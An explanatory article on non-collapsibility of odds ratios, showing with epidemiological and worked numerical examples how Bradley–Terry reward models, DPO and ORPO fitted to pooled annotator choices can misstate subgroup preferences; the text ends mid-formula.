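# Non-collapsibility and hidden subgroups in pooled pairwise preference data

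## What does a reward learned from many people's choices measure?

Pairwise preference data record which of two options a person chose. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect many such records by asking annotators to read a prompt and two candidate responses and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward, a single number for each response, and then adjust the language model to produce high-reward responses more often. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators may want different things, but their choices are all used to fit one reward scale, measured in log-odds. Statisticians have long worried about this unit because merging groups can change an odds ratio, a standard measure of the strength of an effect, even when the ratio is the same in every group. They call this non-collapsibility.

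### From choices to log-odds

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes a running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. In the example, someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response is just the name Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second, as one would expect, since Zuma left office in 2018. If the first response were instead just the name Cyril Ramaphosa, people might well split, because some want only the name and others like the caution.

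Call the bare name A and the cautious answer B, and suppose that 73 of every 100 annotators would pick A. The win probability of A over B is 0.73. The odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, so about 2.7 people pick A for each person who picks B. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.99, which rounds to 1. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds mean that more annotators would pick B.

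| Log-odds | Odds | Win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.98 |

Equal steps down the left column produce very unequal steps down the right. Going from 0 to 1 adds about 23 people in every hundred, while going from 3 to 4 adds about three. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns log-odds back into a probability, and its flattening at the ends causes most of the problems with merged groups.

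### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to rewards, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here r_i and r_j are the rewards of responses i and j. Their difference, the reward gap, equals the log-odds that i beats j. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo set out the model in 1928 for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

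For a single pair of responses, the model assumes almost nothing, because any win probability strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to some reward gap. With three responses, there are three win probabilities to match but only two free gaps, so the odds have to multiply along a chain. If A beats B at about 2.7 to 1, and B beats C at about 2.7 to 1, then A must beat C at about 7.4 to 1. People's choices need not follow this pattern. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

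Only gaps count. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every win probability where it was, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices likely. For each record, with w the response the annotator chose and l the one they passed over, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

and training minimises its average. Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression on differences. For the pair A and B, where A wins 73% of the records, the average loss at a gap g is −0.73 log σ(g) − 0.27 log σ(−g). That comes to 0.69 at g = 0, 0.58 at g = 1 and 0.67 at g = 2. The derivative is σ(g) − 0.73, so the minimum lies exactly where the model's win probability equals the share in the data, at a gap of 1. A larger gap fits the 73 better but pays too much for the 27.

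A reward gap is measured in log-odds. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, describes the difference between two rewards as the log-odds that "a human labeler" will prefer one response to the other, but does not specify which labeler.

### The missing annotator

Each row in a standard preference dataset holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It doesn't identify the person who chose, or if it does, the reward model never receives that information. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for information that affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, the developer of a college admissions chatbot for school students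 asks users whether they want to see material on the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most of the users are well off and prefer other content. The pooled data therefore favour leaving the grant out, and they don't identify the students who could not afford college without it.

So what does the loss aim at when annotators differ? Let each annotator belong to a subgroup u, a set of people who share a reward function, and let g_u be the gap between A and B in that subgroup. A randomly drawn annotator then prefers A with probability

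P̄(A preferred to B) = average over u of σ(g_u)

where larger subgroups weigh more. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the population's preferences in this form, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, define the object of reward learning in the same way, as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to the other. The order of operations is the thing to watch: first the sigmoid within each subgroup, then the average.

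That the Bradley–Terry loss really does chase this average is a theorem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the loss equals a constant plus a sum over pairs, in which each pair contributes the divergence between its win probability in the data and the one the model predicts, weighted by how often the pair occurs. If some reward function reproduces all the win probabilities in the data, the minimiser reproduces them too. With just one pair that is always possible, and the pooled reward, meaning the one fitted to everybody's choices together, satisfies

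pooled gap = log( P̄ / (1 − P̄) )

It is the log-odds of an average probability.

The average in the formula is over the people who judged the pair, and it matches the average over the whole population only if the developer assigned annotators at random. Developers also don't usually observe the 73 out of 100. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors, and to save money they sent most comparisons to just one of them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a given response typically appears in a single comparison. The reward model therefore has to infer the share from similar prompts and responses elsewhere in the data, and the formula describes what it would reach with unlimited data and enough flexibility. Some developers also collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every record for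 our pair would then have A winning, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew instead of reaching a minimum at 1.

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this agreement rate is a different quantity from the 73% win probability in the example. Two randomly drawn annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is the win probability, so a p of 0.73 gives an agreement rate of 0.61. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would need a split of about 84 to 16, or log-odds of 1.6, though real datasets surely mix easy pairs with hard ones.

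The chance in the Bradley–Terry formula can come from two places. One person might waver, picking A on 73 days out of 100, or each person might be perfectly consistent, so that the chance lies entirely in who gets the task. Sun and colleagues derive the model the second way. They assume that every response has one true utility, to which each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the difference between an annotator's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. The share of annotators who pick i over j is then exactly σ(r_i − r_j). This treats disagreement as random variation around a shared utility, drawn afresh for every comparison. The assumption fails if one group of annotators consistently likes caution and another consistently dislikes it, and an anonymous dataset doesn't directly show whether such groups exist.

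Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their method aligned the model to a particular group of labelers, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when labelers disagree. They gave the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, where a developer might want to give more weight to the preferences of that group's members.

### From reward to policy

Nobody uses a reward for its own sake. Its purpose is to change the policy, π(y|x), which is the probability that the language model produces response y to prompt x. Developers start from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model after some ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, and look for the policy that maximises

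average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the reference, and β > 0 sets the price of moving. The best policy has a closed form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. A small β means that reward counts for a lot. (Conventions vary: Halpern and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.) Comparing two responses removes Z:

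log π(A)/π(B) = log π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) + (r_A − r_B)/β

Under this equation, the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy is about 160,000 times likelier to produce B than A, a log-ratio of −12. Ratios this large are plausible for whole texts, because their probabilities multiply word by word. A reward gap of 1 in A's favor adds 10 to the log-ratio, which leaves −2, so the trained model still produces B about seven times as often as A. A gap of 1.5 adds 15, which gives 3, so the model produces A about twenty times as often as B. Most annotators prefer A in both cases. Anything that changes the size of the pooled gap, including the way it averages over people, can therefore change what the model does.

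### DPO and ORPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the closed form above for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels from any reward gap. Putting the gap into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss,

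−log σ( β log π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) )

which developers can minimise directly over the policy. Every policy now carries an implied reward. With β = 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of A relative to B by 10, compared with the reference, implies a reward gap of 1. Since the records and the logistic loss are the same as before, the target is the same too: the log-odds of the average win probability.

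Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only when the best policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. The example with the gap of 1 does not meet this condition. The condition does identify the cases where DPO's loss can fall while the model still favours the response people like less. But the substitution is an identity and holds for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, DPO therefore arrives at the same policy as the KL-regularised objective, even if the reference policy heavily favours B.

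Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) has odds in its name, and they are easy to confuse with the annotators' odds. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, dropped the reference policy and defined

odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x))

where P(y|x) is the language model's own probability of generating the response, in a version that corrects for length: the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. The loss is

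L_SFT + λ · [ −log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) ) ]

in which L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss that makes the chosen response more likely, and λ is a weight.

The odds of 2.7 in the earlier example meant that 2.7 people pick A for each person who picks B. ORPO's odds instead compare the model generating a response with the model not generating it, and only loosely, because they are corrected for length. A hundred-token response with a mean token probability of 0.5 has ORPO odds of 1, as if the model produced it half the time, but its actual probability is below one in 10^30. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) note in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that the length-corrected quantity is no longer strictly a probability.

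ORPO's odds term is a Bradley–Terry loss with the log-odds of generation as the score, since Gorbatovski and colleagues write it as −log σ of a difference between two scores. DPO uses the same model of choice, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) suggests two different theories by listing ORPO's preference model as "odds ratio" and DPO's as "Bradley–Terry". Suppose A's mean token probability is 0.50 and B's is 0.27. Their log-odds of generation are 0 and −1, and the sigmoid turns the difference of 1 into a prediction that 73% of annotators prefer A.

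| Method | Score s(y) inside −log σ( s(y_w) − s(y_l) ) |
|---|---|
| Reward model | r(x,y) |
| DPO | β log( π(y\|x)/π_ref(y\|x) ) |
| ORPO, odds term | log( P(y\|x)/(1 − P(y\|x)) ) |

On pooled data, ORPO's odds term alone pulls the difference in generation log-odds towards the log-odds of the average win probability. The full loss does not settle there because it also includes L_SFT, which has a stronger pull. In the runs that Hong and colleagues report for models with 2.7 and 7 billion parameters, λ, the weight on the odds term, was between 0.1 and 0.25. The result that is exact for a reward model or DPO therefore applies to only one part of ORPO's loss. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, using DPO's score or ORPO's made little difference to quality once they had tuned each method and moved the fine-tuning into a separate stage.

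### One gap, several populations

All of these methods would get the same result from the 73% who chose the bare name, but many populations could have produced that figure. Each person might pick A with probability 0.73. Or 73% of people might always pick A while the rest always pick B. Or half the annotators might pick A 96% of the time, a reward gap of about 3.2, while the other half are indifferent, with a gap of zero; the average of 0.96 and 0.50 is again 0.73. With one anonymous label per comparison, these populations generate identical data for the pair, and the pooled gap is 1 in each case.

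That number is everyone's reward gap in the first population, but in the last it matches neither subgroup's gap nor the average of the two, which is 1.6. Shirali and colleagues argue that the average reward is the natural objective for a shared model, but that nobody can learn it from anonymous comparisons.

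## Why can an odds ratio change when groups are merged?

Medical researchers encountered this problem long before reward models existed. In a clinical trial, some patients get a treatment and others don't, and researchers record whether each patient has some outcome, such as recovery. The odds ratio is the odds of the outcome with treatment divided by the odds without treatment. Its logarithm is a difference in log-odds, the same unit as a reward gap. Researchers can compute the odds ratio for all the patients together, or separately within groups of similar patients, which epidemiologists call strata. The results can differ even in a perfectly run trial of unlimited size.

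### From 2.67 to 2.25

*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) gives a small hypothetical example. Half the people belong to stratum 1, where the outcome is common, and half to stratum 0, where it is less common. Within each stratum, half get the treatment. Epidemiologists call the probability of the outcome "risk", whether the outcome is good or bad.

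| | Stratum 1 | Stratum 0 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with treatment | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Risk without treatment | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Risk difference | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Risk ratio | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.25 |

In stratum 1 the odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4 with treatment and 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 without, so the odds ratio is 4/1.5 = 2.67. In stratum 0 the odds are 0.67 and 0.25, which also gives 2.67. In the merged column they are 1.5 and 0.67, which gives 2.25. So the treatment raises the odds by 167% in each stratum but by only 125% in the merged population, even though that population contains only the two strata. The treatment adds 20 percentage points to the risk in both strata and in the merged population.

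An odds ratio can change when groups are merged because treatment changes the mix of strata in the denominator of the odds. Odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, and treatment changes both numbers. Suppose the treated and untreated groups each have 1,000 people from each stratum. In the treated group, 200 people from stratum 1 and 600 from stratum 0 don't have the outcome, so stratum 1 makes up a quarter of the denominator. In the untreated group, the numbers are 400 and 800, so stratum 1 makes up a third. The denominator of a risk includes everyone, so treatment doesn't change the mix there.

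### Two definitions of collapsible

Greenland and colleagues call a measure strictly collapsible if it has the same value in every stratum and in the merged table. In the example, the risk difference is strictly collapsible. The odds ratio isn't, because its merged value differs from the one shared by the strata. The risk ratio isn't either, but only because it varies between the strata.

A weaker definition of collapsibility allows a measure to differ between strata. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath (2023), in *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models*, call a measure collapsible if some weighted average of its conditional values (those within strata) equals its marginal value (that for the whole population). The risk ratio meets this definition because its merged value of 1.50 is three quarters of 1.33 plus one quarter of 2.00. Each stratum's weight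 is its share of the outcomes that would occur without treatment, and stratum 1 would have three times as many as stratum 2. The odds ratio does not meet the definition, because any weighted average of 2.67 and 2.67 is 2.67, while the merged value is 2.25.

*Adjustments and their Consequences* (Greenland and Pearl, 2010) traces much of the confusion in the literature to the stage at which the analyst averages. Computing an odds ratio in each stratum and then averaging them gives 2.67 here. Averaging the risks over the strata and then computing a single odds ratio, which is called standardisation, gives 2.25. A Bradley–Terry loss on pooled data effectively uses standardisation, because it averages win probabilities before it takes log-odds. For a risk difference, both orders give the same result as long as the weights are the strata's shares of the population.

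### The bend in the logit

Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain the whole matter with one function. Let f be the link function, which converts a probability to the scale on which the analyst measures effects: the probability itself for risk differences, its logarithm for risk ratios, or its log-odds (the logit) for odds ratios. Let ν be the conditional effect on that scale, and assume that it is the same in every stratum. A stratum whose risk without treatment is p then has, with treatment, a risk of

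g(p) = f⁻¹( f(p) + ν )

One converts the risk to the chosen scale, adds the effect, and converts back. Daniel and colleagues call g the characteristic collapsibility function. It takes these forms:

| Measure | Link f(p) | g(p) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p | p + ν | straight line |
| Risk ratio | log p | e^ν · p | straight line |
| Odds ratio θ = e^ν | log( p/(1−p) ) | θp / (1 + (θ−1)p) | curve |

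With θ = 2.67, the curve maps 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8, as in the 1999 table. It maps 0.4, the merged risk without treatment, to 0.64, so the merged risk with treatment would have to be 0.64 for the odds ratio to stay at 2.67. The actual merged risk with treatment is 0.60, the average of 0.4 and 0.8, and this difference of four percentage points accounts for the entire drop in the odds ratio from 2.67 to 2.25.

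Jensen's inequality makes this result general. If a curve bends downwards, the average of its values at several points lies below its value at the average point. For a positive ν, the odds-ratio curve bends downwards from 0 to 1, so the merged risk with treatment is lower than the conditional odds ratio would require. It is still higher than the merged risk without treatment, because g(p) is greater than p in every stratum. For a negative ν, the curve bends upwards and both inequalities reverse. The marginal log-odds ratio therefore lies between zero and the conditional one, so merging can weaken an effect in this setting but can't reverse it. The two are equal only if the treatment has no effect or all strata have the same risk without treatment.

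The odds ratio is useful despite its curve because measures that follow a straight line can produce impossible probabilities. Adding 0.2 to a risk of 0.9 gives 1.1, and doubling a risk of 0.6 gives 1.2. A constant odds ratio never does this, because its curve maps a risk of 0 to 0 and a risk of 1 to 1. The only straight line that does the same is the diagonal, which leaves every risk unchanged, so any other odds ratio must produce a curve.

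Daniel and colleagues also give a more extreme example, in which a covariate C (a characteristic patients have before treatment) is spread evenly from −10 to 10. A patient's log-odds of the outcome are C without treatment and C + log 10 with it, so the conditional odds ratio is 10 for every patient. Treatment raises the risk from 4.7% to 33.2% at C = −3, and from 88.1% to 98.7% at C = 2. The average risk across all patients rises from 50% to only about 61.5%, which gives a marginal odds ratio of about 1.6.

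The drop from 10 to 1.6 is so large because most of these patients are nearly certain either to have the outcome or not to. At C = −8, the treatment multiplies the odds by ten but raises the risk only from 0.03% to 0.3%. At C = 8, almost everyone has the outcome with or without treatment. The treatment changes many outcomes only among patients near the middle of the range, and the average also includes all the patients whose risk barely changes.

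Each set of covariates has its own conditional odds ratio, so a conditional odds ratio means little unless the analyst names the covariates. There is also no natural point at which to stop adding them. Suppose each patient's outcome is fully determined, both with and without treatment. As the analyst conditions on more of the outcome's causes, the risks within strata move towards 0 and 1. Daniel and colleagues point out that the conditional log-odds ratio then grows without limit, and becomes infinite once the analyst has included every cause.

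### How much the effect shrinks

Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi showed in 1984 that leaving out a covariate that predicts the outcome can change the estimated effect even when patients are randomised, except in models with an identity or log link. Neuhaus and Jewell then showed that the direction of the change depends on the geometry of the link function, in *A Geometric Approach to Assess Bias Due to Omitted Covariates* (a 1991 working paper, published in *Biometrika* in 1993). Daniel and colleagues modelled their curves on geometric plots of this kind.

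The size of the change depends on how much the patients differ. Suppose a hidden factor adds an amount u to each patient's log-odds, with or without treatment, and suppose u follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The marginal probability for patients whose log-odds would otherwise be z is the average of σ(z + u). As *Estimation of group means in generalized linear mixed models* (2019) notes, this integral has no closed form. But the sigmoid looks very much like a rescaled cumulative normal curve, Φ:

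σ(z) ≈ Φ(cz), with c = 16√3/(15π) ≈ 0.588

Averaging a cumulative normal curve over normally distributed shifts gives another such curve, only flatter. In symbols, the average of Φ(cz + cu) is exactly Φ( cz/√(1 + c²s²) ). Converting back to the sigmoid and using c² ≈ 0.346,

average of σ(z + u) ≈ σ( z/√(1 + 0.346s²) )

Every log-odds shrinks by the same factor, and so does the difference between any two of them:

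marginal ≈ conditional / √(1 + 0.346s²)

Both effects here are log-odds ratios. The approximation comes from a 1988 paper by Zeger, Liang and Albert. The table applies it to a conditional odds ratio of 2.67. The second column expresses s in terms of risks, for a population whose median patient has a 50% chance of the outcome.

| s | Risks of the middle 95% of patients | Shrinkage factor | Marginal odds ratio |
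|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% to 73% | 0.96 | 2.56 |
| 1 | 12% to 88% | 0.86 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2% to 98% | 0.65 | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.3% to 99.7% | 0.49 | 1.62 |

Merging groups barely shrinks the effect when patients differ modestly, but shrinks it by a third or more when many patients' outcomes are close to certain.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues tested the formula in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* (2015), using simulated patients from 100 medical centres with different underlying risks. They fitted models to samples of 1,000 patients from 20 centres and predicted outcomes for patients elsewhere. When they used the conditional coefficients as if those coefficients applied to an average patient anywhere, the predictions were too extreme. With the largest differences between centres, an s of about 1.2, the predicted log-odds had to be multiplied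 by 0.79 to match the outcomes. The formula gives 0.82 for that s. They attributed the error entirely to this use of the coefficients, ruling out overfitting because the simulated data contained many events. After they shrank the coefficients by the formula, the predictions needed a further correction of only 0.96, close to the 0.98 needed when they computed the integral numerically.

Those centres followed the normal distribution that the formula assumes. In the 1999 table, where the hidden factor has two values and s is about 0.9, the formula gives a marginal odds ratio of 2.38, but the true value is 2.25. For Daniel and colleagues' evenly spread covariate, it gives 1.9 instead of 1.6. The formula is a good guide to the size of the effect, but a poor substitute for the actual average when a population consists of a few distinct groups.

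The size of the change depends on the baseline risk and the strength of the other risk factor. Whitcomb and Naimi (2020), in *Defining, Quantifying, and Interpreting “Noncollapsibility” in Epidemiologic Studies of Measures of “Effect”*, calculated it for a range of cases, including some in which an exposure triples the odds of disease and a quarter of people carry an unrelated risk factor. If 10% of people with neither get the disease, the merged odds ratio is 2.85 instead of 3 when the risk factor also triples the odds, and 2.35 when it multiplies them by ten. If the baseline risk is 1%, the two figures are 2.97 and 2.78, because odds and risks are nearly the same when an outcome is rare.

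Whitcomb and Naimi contrast these cases with a well-known example from Miettinen and Cook (1981). In that example, the exposure raises risk from 1% to 5% in one half of the population and from 95% to 99% in the other. The odds ratio is 5.21 in each half. When the halves are merged, the risk rises from 48% to 52%, and the odds ratio is 1.17. Whitcomb and Naimi call such scenarios unlikely and extreme, which seems fair for most diseases.

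The mismatch can still cause harm in ordinary medicine. Van Amsterdam and Ranganath describe prediction models for breast cancer and heart disease that apply a trial's odds ratio to individual patients. An odds ratio of 0.5 would cut a 40% risk to 25%, and would cut a risk below 1% by less than half a percentage point. This calculation needs the conditional odds ratio, but trials often report the marginal one. The two differ more when patient characteristics are more strongly linked to the outcome, so the trial's figure is least accurate where patients differ most, which is where individual predictions would be most useful.

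### Confounding without non-collapsibility, and the reverse

Analysts usually suspect confounding when an estimate changes after they separate the strata. In a comparison of a treated group with an untreated one, Greenland and colleagues say that confounding is present if the untreated group's outcomes differ from those the treated group would have had without treatment. This definition is about what would have happened to people, not whether a measure changes when tables are merged.

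Their 1999 paper gives an example of each problem occurring without the other. In both examples, the treated group contains 1,000 people from each stratum, with the risks in the table above. The group's overall risk is 0.60 with treatment and would have been 0.40 without it, so the treatment's true effect is to multiply the group's odds by 2.25.

If the untreated group also has 1,000 people from each stratum, its risk is 0.40, which is what the treated group's risk would have been without treatment. There is therefore no confounding, and the comparison gives the correct odds ratio of 2.25 for the merged group. The odds ratio within each stratum is 2.67, but the change from 2.67 to 2.25 is not a sign of bias.

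Now suppose the untreated group has 1,500 people from stratum 0 and, as before, 1,000 from stratum 1. Its overall risk falls to 0.36 and its odds to 0.5625. Dividing the treated group's odds of 1.5 by 0.5625 gives 2.67, the same as in both strata, so the odds ratio collapses. But 2.67 overstates the true effect of 2.25, because the untreated group contains too many people from the low-risk stratum. An analyst who concluded from the matching odds ratios that the merged estimate was unbiased would again be wrong.

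The coincidence comes from the denominators of the odds, which count the people without the outcome. In the altered example, these include 200 from stratum 1 and 600 from stratum 0 among the treated, and 400 and 1,200 among the untreated, so stratum 1 makes up a quarter of each denominator. Greenland and Pearl give the general rule that the odds ratio is strictly collapsible if stratum membership is unrelated to treatment among people with the same outcome. The strata do not confound the comparison if membership is unrelated to treatment among everybody. When the strata and the treatment both affect the outcome, a dataset that meets one of these conditions will usually fail the other.

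With risk differences and risk ratios, confounding and non-collapsibility are either both present or both absent, as long as the strata capture everything that matters for confounding. That may be why people often treat them as one problem. A common way to look for confounders is to add a variable to the model and see whether the estimate changes. With odds ratios, either problem can change the estimate, so this check doesn't distinguish between them.

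Daniel and colleagues' simulations separate non-collapsibility from confounding. They generated 1,000 datasets with a conditional log-odds ratio of 1.00 and a covariate that affected the outcome but not who got the treatment. An analysis that ignored the covariate gave 0.86 on average, close to the marginal effect of 0.87. When they made the covariate a confounder, the same analysis gave 1.60. Confounding had raised the estimate by 0.73 from the marginal effect. Comparing 1.60 with the conditional 1.00 would understate the confounding as 0.60, because non-collapsibility lowers the log-odds ratio by 0.13.

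### Case-control studies

So far the researchers have followed everybody and counted outcomes. In a case-control study, they start from the people who got a disease, the cases, and pick a sample of other people, the controls, for comparison. They nearly always report the result as an odds ratio. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, shows that whether this odds ratio is collapsible depends on how the researchers chose the controls, although many epidemiologists assume that any odds ratio from such a study must be non-collapsible.

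He imagines 40,000 people followed for ten years, half of them exposed to a hazard, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. Among men, 40% of the exposed and 20% of the unexposed fall ill. Among women, 20% and 10% do. The risk ratio is 2.00 for men, for women and for everyone. The odds ratio is 2.67 for men and 2.25 for women (the match with the 1999 figures is an accident), and 2.43 in the merged table. The merged odds ratio lies between the other two, so some weighted average of them would produce it. But the standard method of adjusting for sex gives 2.50, even though sex is not a confounder here.

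There are 9,000 cases, 6,000 of them exposed. A researcher who wants 9,000 controls can draw them from three different pools:

| Controls come from | Merged odds ratio | Adjusted for sex | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People still healthy after ten years | 2.43 | 2.50 | Odds ratio in the full population |
| Everyone present at the start | 2.00 | 2.00 | Risk ratio |
| Person-years at risk | 2.18 | 2.20 | Ratio of disease rates |

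Each row uses the same formula, the ratio of exposed to unexposed cases divided by the same ratio among the controls. When the controls come from everyone present at the start, about half are exposed, and the formula gives (6,000/3,000)/(4,500/4,500), or 2.00. When they come only from people who stayed healthy, fewer of them are exposed, because more of the exposed have fallen ill, and the odds ratio rises to 2.43. Drawing controls from person-years, the time people spend under observation before falling ill, gives a value in between, because someone who falls ill halfway through still contributes five years.

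Pearce regards the discrepancies in his example as trivial, even though 22.5% of his imaginary population falls ill, which is high for a disease. He adds that most modern studies sample controls by person-years, and that few still draw them only from people who stayed healthy. For rare diseases, the three methods give nearly the same answer. A study of a rare disease may have as many cases as controls, so that the odds within the study are close to 1. Its odds ratio is still almost exactly collapsible, because the disease is rare in the population the cases and controls came from.

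## Do pooled Bradley–Terry rewards match any group's preferences?

When annotators compare two responses directly, the reward gap between them is the log of the odds that one is preferred to the other. The problems with merging groups in the medical studies involved ratios of two odds. A reward model usually also learns about a pair from how each response fared against others, and a gap calculated that way is the log of such a ratio. The worked examples below are original calculations that a reader can check with the sigmoid function and a calculator.

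### One pair, compared directly

Take again the question about the South African president, with A the bare name and B the cautious answer. Suppose half the annotators have a reward gap of +3 in A's favour, and the other half have a gap of −1, so they mildly prefer B. A wins with probability 0.953 in the first half and 0.269 in the second. The average probability is 0.611, which has log-odds of 0.45. No annotator has a reward gap of 0.45, and the average gap is 1.

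The pooled gap for a single pair always lies between the lowest and highest group gaps, because the pooled win probability is an average of the groups' win probabilities and log-odds rise with probability. If every group has the same gap, pooling changes nothing. The gap is even collapsible under the looser definition, because 0.45 is a weighted average of 3 and −1. But the weights don't match the groups' sizes. The half with the strong preference gets 36% of the weight, and the half with the mild one gets 64%.

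Pooling gives too little weight to strong preferences because each vote records which response an annotator chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Suppose everyone prefers A, half with a reward gap of 0.5 and half with a gap of 4. The pooled gap is 1.40, well below the average of 2.25. Multiplying the stronger gap by ten, to 40, raises the pooled gap only to 1.46, since those annotators were already picking A 98% of the time. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) modifies DPO for annotators who may agree on the direction but differ in how sharply they distinguish between responses.

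*PEBS* (2026), which deals with annotators who use a 0–100 rating scale in different ways, describes a pooled reward model as fitting the average rater but no actual one. With log-odds, the pooled fit misses the average annotator too. If two equally large groups have gaps of +3 and −3, the pooled gap is zero, the same as for people with no preference, although both groups have strong preferences. In a simulation in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), two annotators had strong but opposing preferences, which left large regions where the pooled win probability was close to one half. A model adapted to the pooled choices as if one annotator had made them missed the regions that each annotator liked best.

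### The same gap through a third response

Bradley–Terry rewards also give the gap between A and B from their results against some other response C:

r_A − r_B = (r_A − r_C) − (r_B − r_C) = log [ odds(A beats C) / odds(B beats C) ]

This has the same form as the odds ratio in a clinical trial. Comparing A rather than B with C corresponds to the treatment, beating C is the outcome, and the annotator subgroups are the strata.

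Let C be a long essay on South African politics. Half the annotators are fans of such essays and half are critics. For all annotators, A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. C has a reward of +3 among fans and −3 among critics.

| | Fans of C | Critics of C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| A beats C | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| B beats C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Gap of A over B, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
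| Gap of A over B, through C | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Both routes give the right answer within each group. In the pooled data, the direct route still gives 1 but the route through C gives 0.20, even though all the annotators hold the same view of A and B.

As with the patients whose outcomes were nearly certain, few people would change their choice. Most fans pick the essay, C, whatever it is up against, and most critics reject it. Replacing B with A changes the choice of about seven in every hundred fans and three in every hundred critics, so the pooled win rate against C rises from 50% to 55%. Near an even split, this five-point rise adds only 0.20 to the log-odds. Among fans, where the win rate against C starts low, the seven-point rise adds 1.

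Confounding does not cause this, because the same mix of fans and critics judges both comparisons. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (Gao and Hastie, 2021) uses the same structure to explain non-collapsibility in randomised experiments. In its model, an unobserved two-valued variable Z sets a patient's log-odds without treatment, and treatment adds a fixed amount. When Z is −3 or +3 and the treatment effect is 1, the model gives the last two win rates in each column of the table.

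The gap through C shrinks as people disagree more strongly about C. With rewards for the essay of ±1 instead of ±3, the gap is 0.80. With ±2 it is 0.45, and with ±4 it is 0.08. It never falls to zero or below, since merging can't reverse a shared odds ratio when the same people judge both comparisons. Preferences about at least some responses can plausibly be as polarised as a population in which half the people have a 5% risk and the other half a 95% risk, though such a population is easy to dismiss in medicine.

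Statisticians have long been able to represent this by giving each judge a random effect, which makes a judge's choices correlated whenever they involve the same object (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012). A fan who picks the essay over A will probably pick it over B too. A reward model fitted to anonymous records treats the two choices as unrelated.

### Why a mixture is not a Bradley–Terry model

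Each group in the essay example follows a Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the population as a whole does not follow one. In the pooled data, A leads B by 1 and C by only 0.20, yet B and C are level. Under a Bradley–Terry model, B and C would then have equal rewards, so A would lead both by the same amount.

Shirali and colleagues prove the general point by going round the three responses in both directions. In any Bradley–Terry model,

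P(A beats B) · P(B beats C) · P(C beats A) = P(B beats A) · P(C beats B) · P(A beats C)

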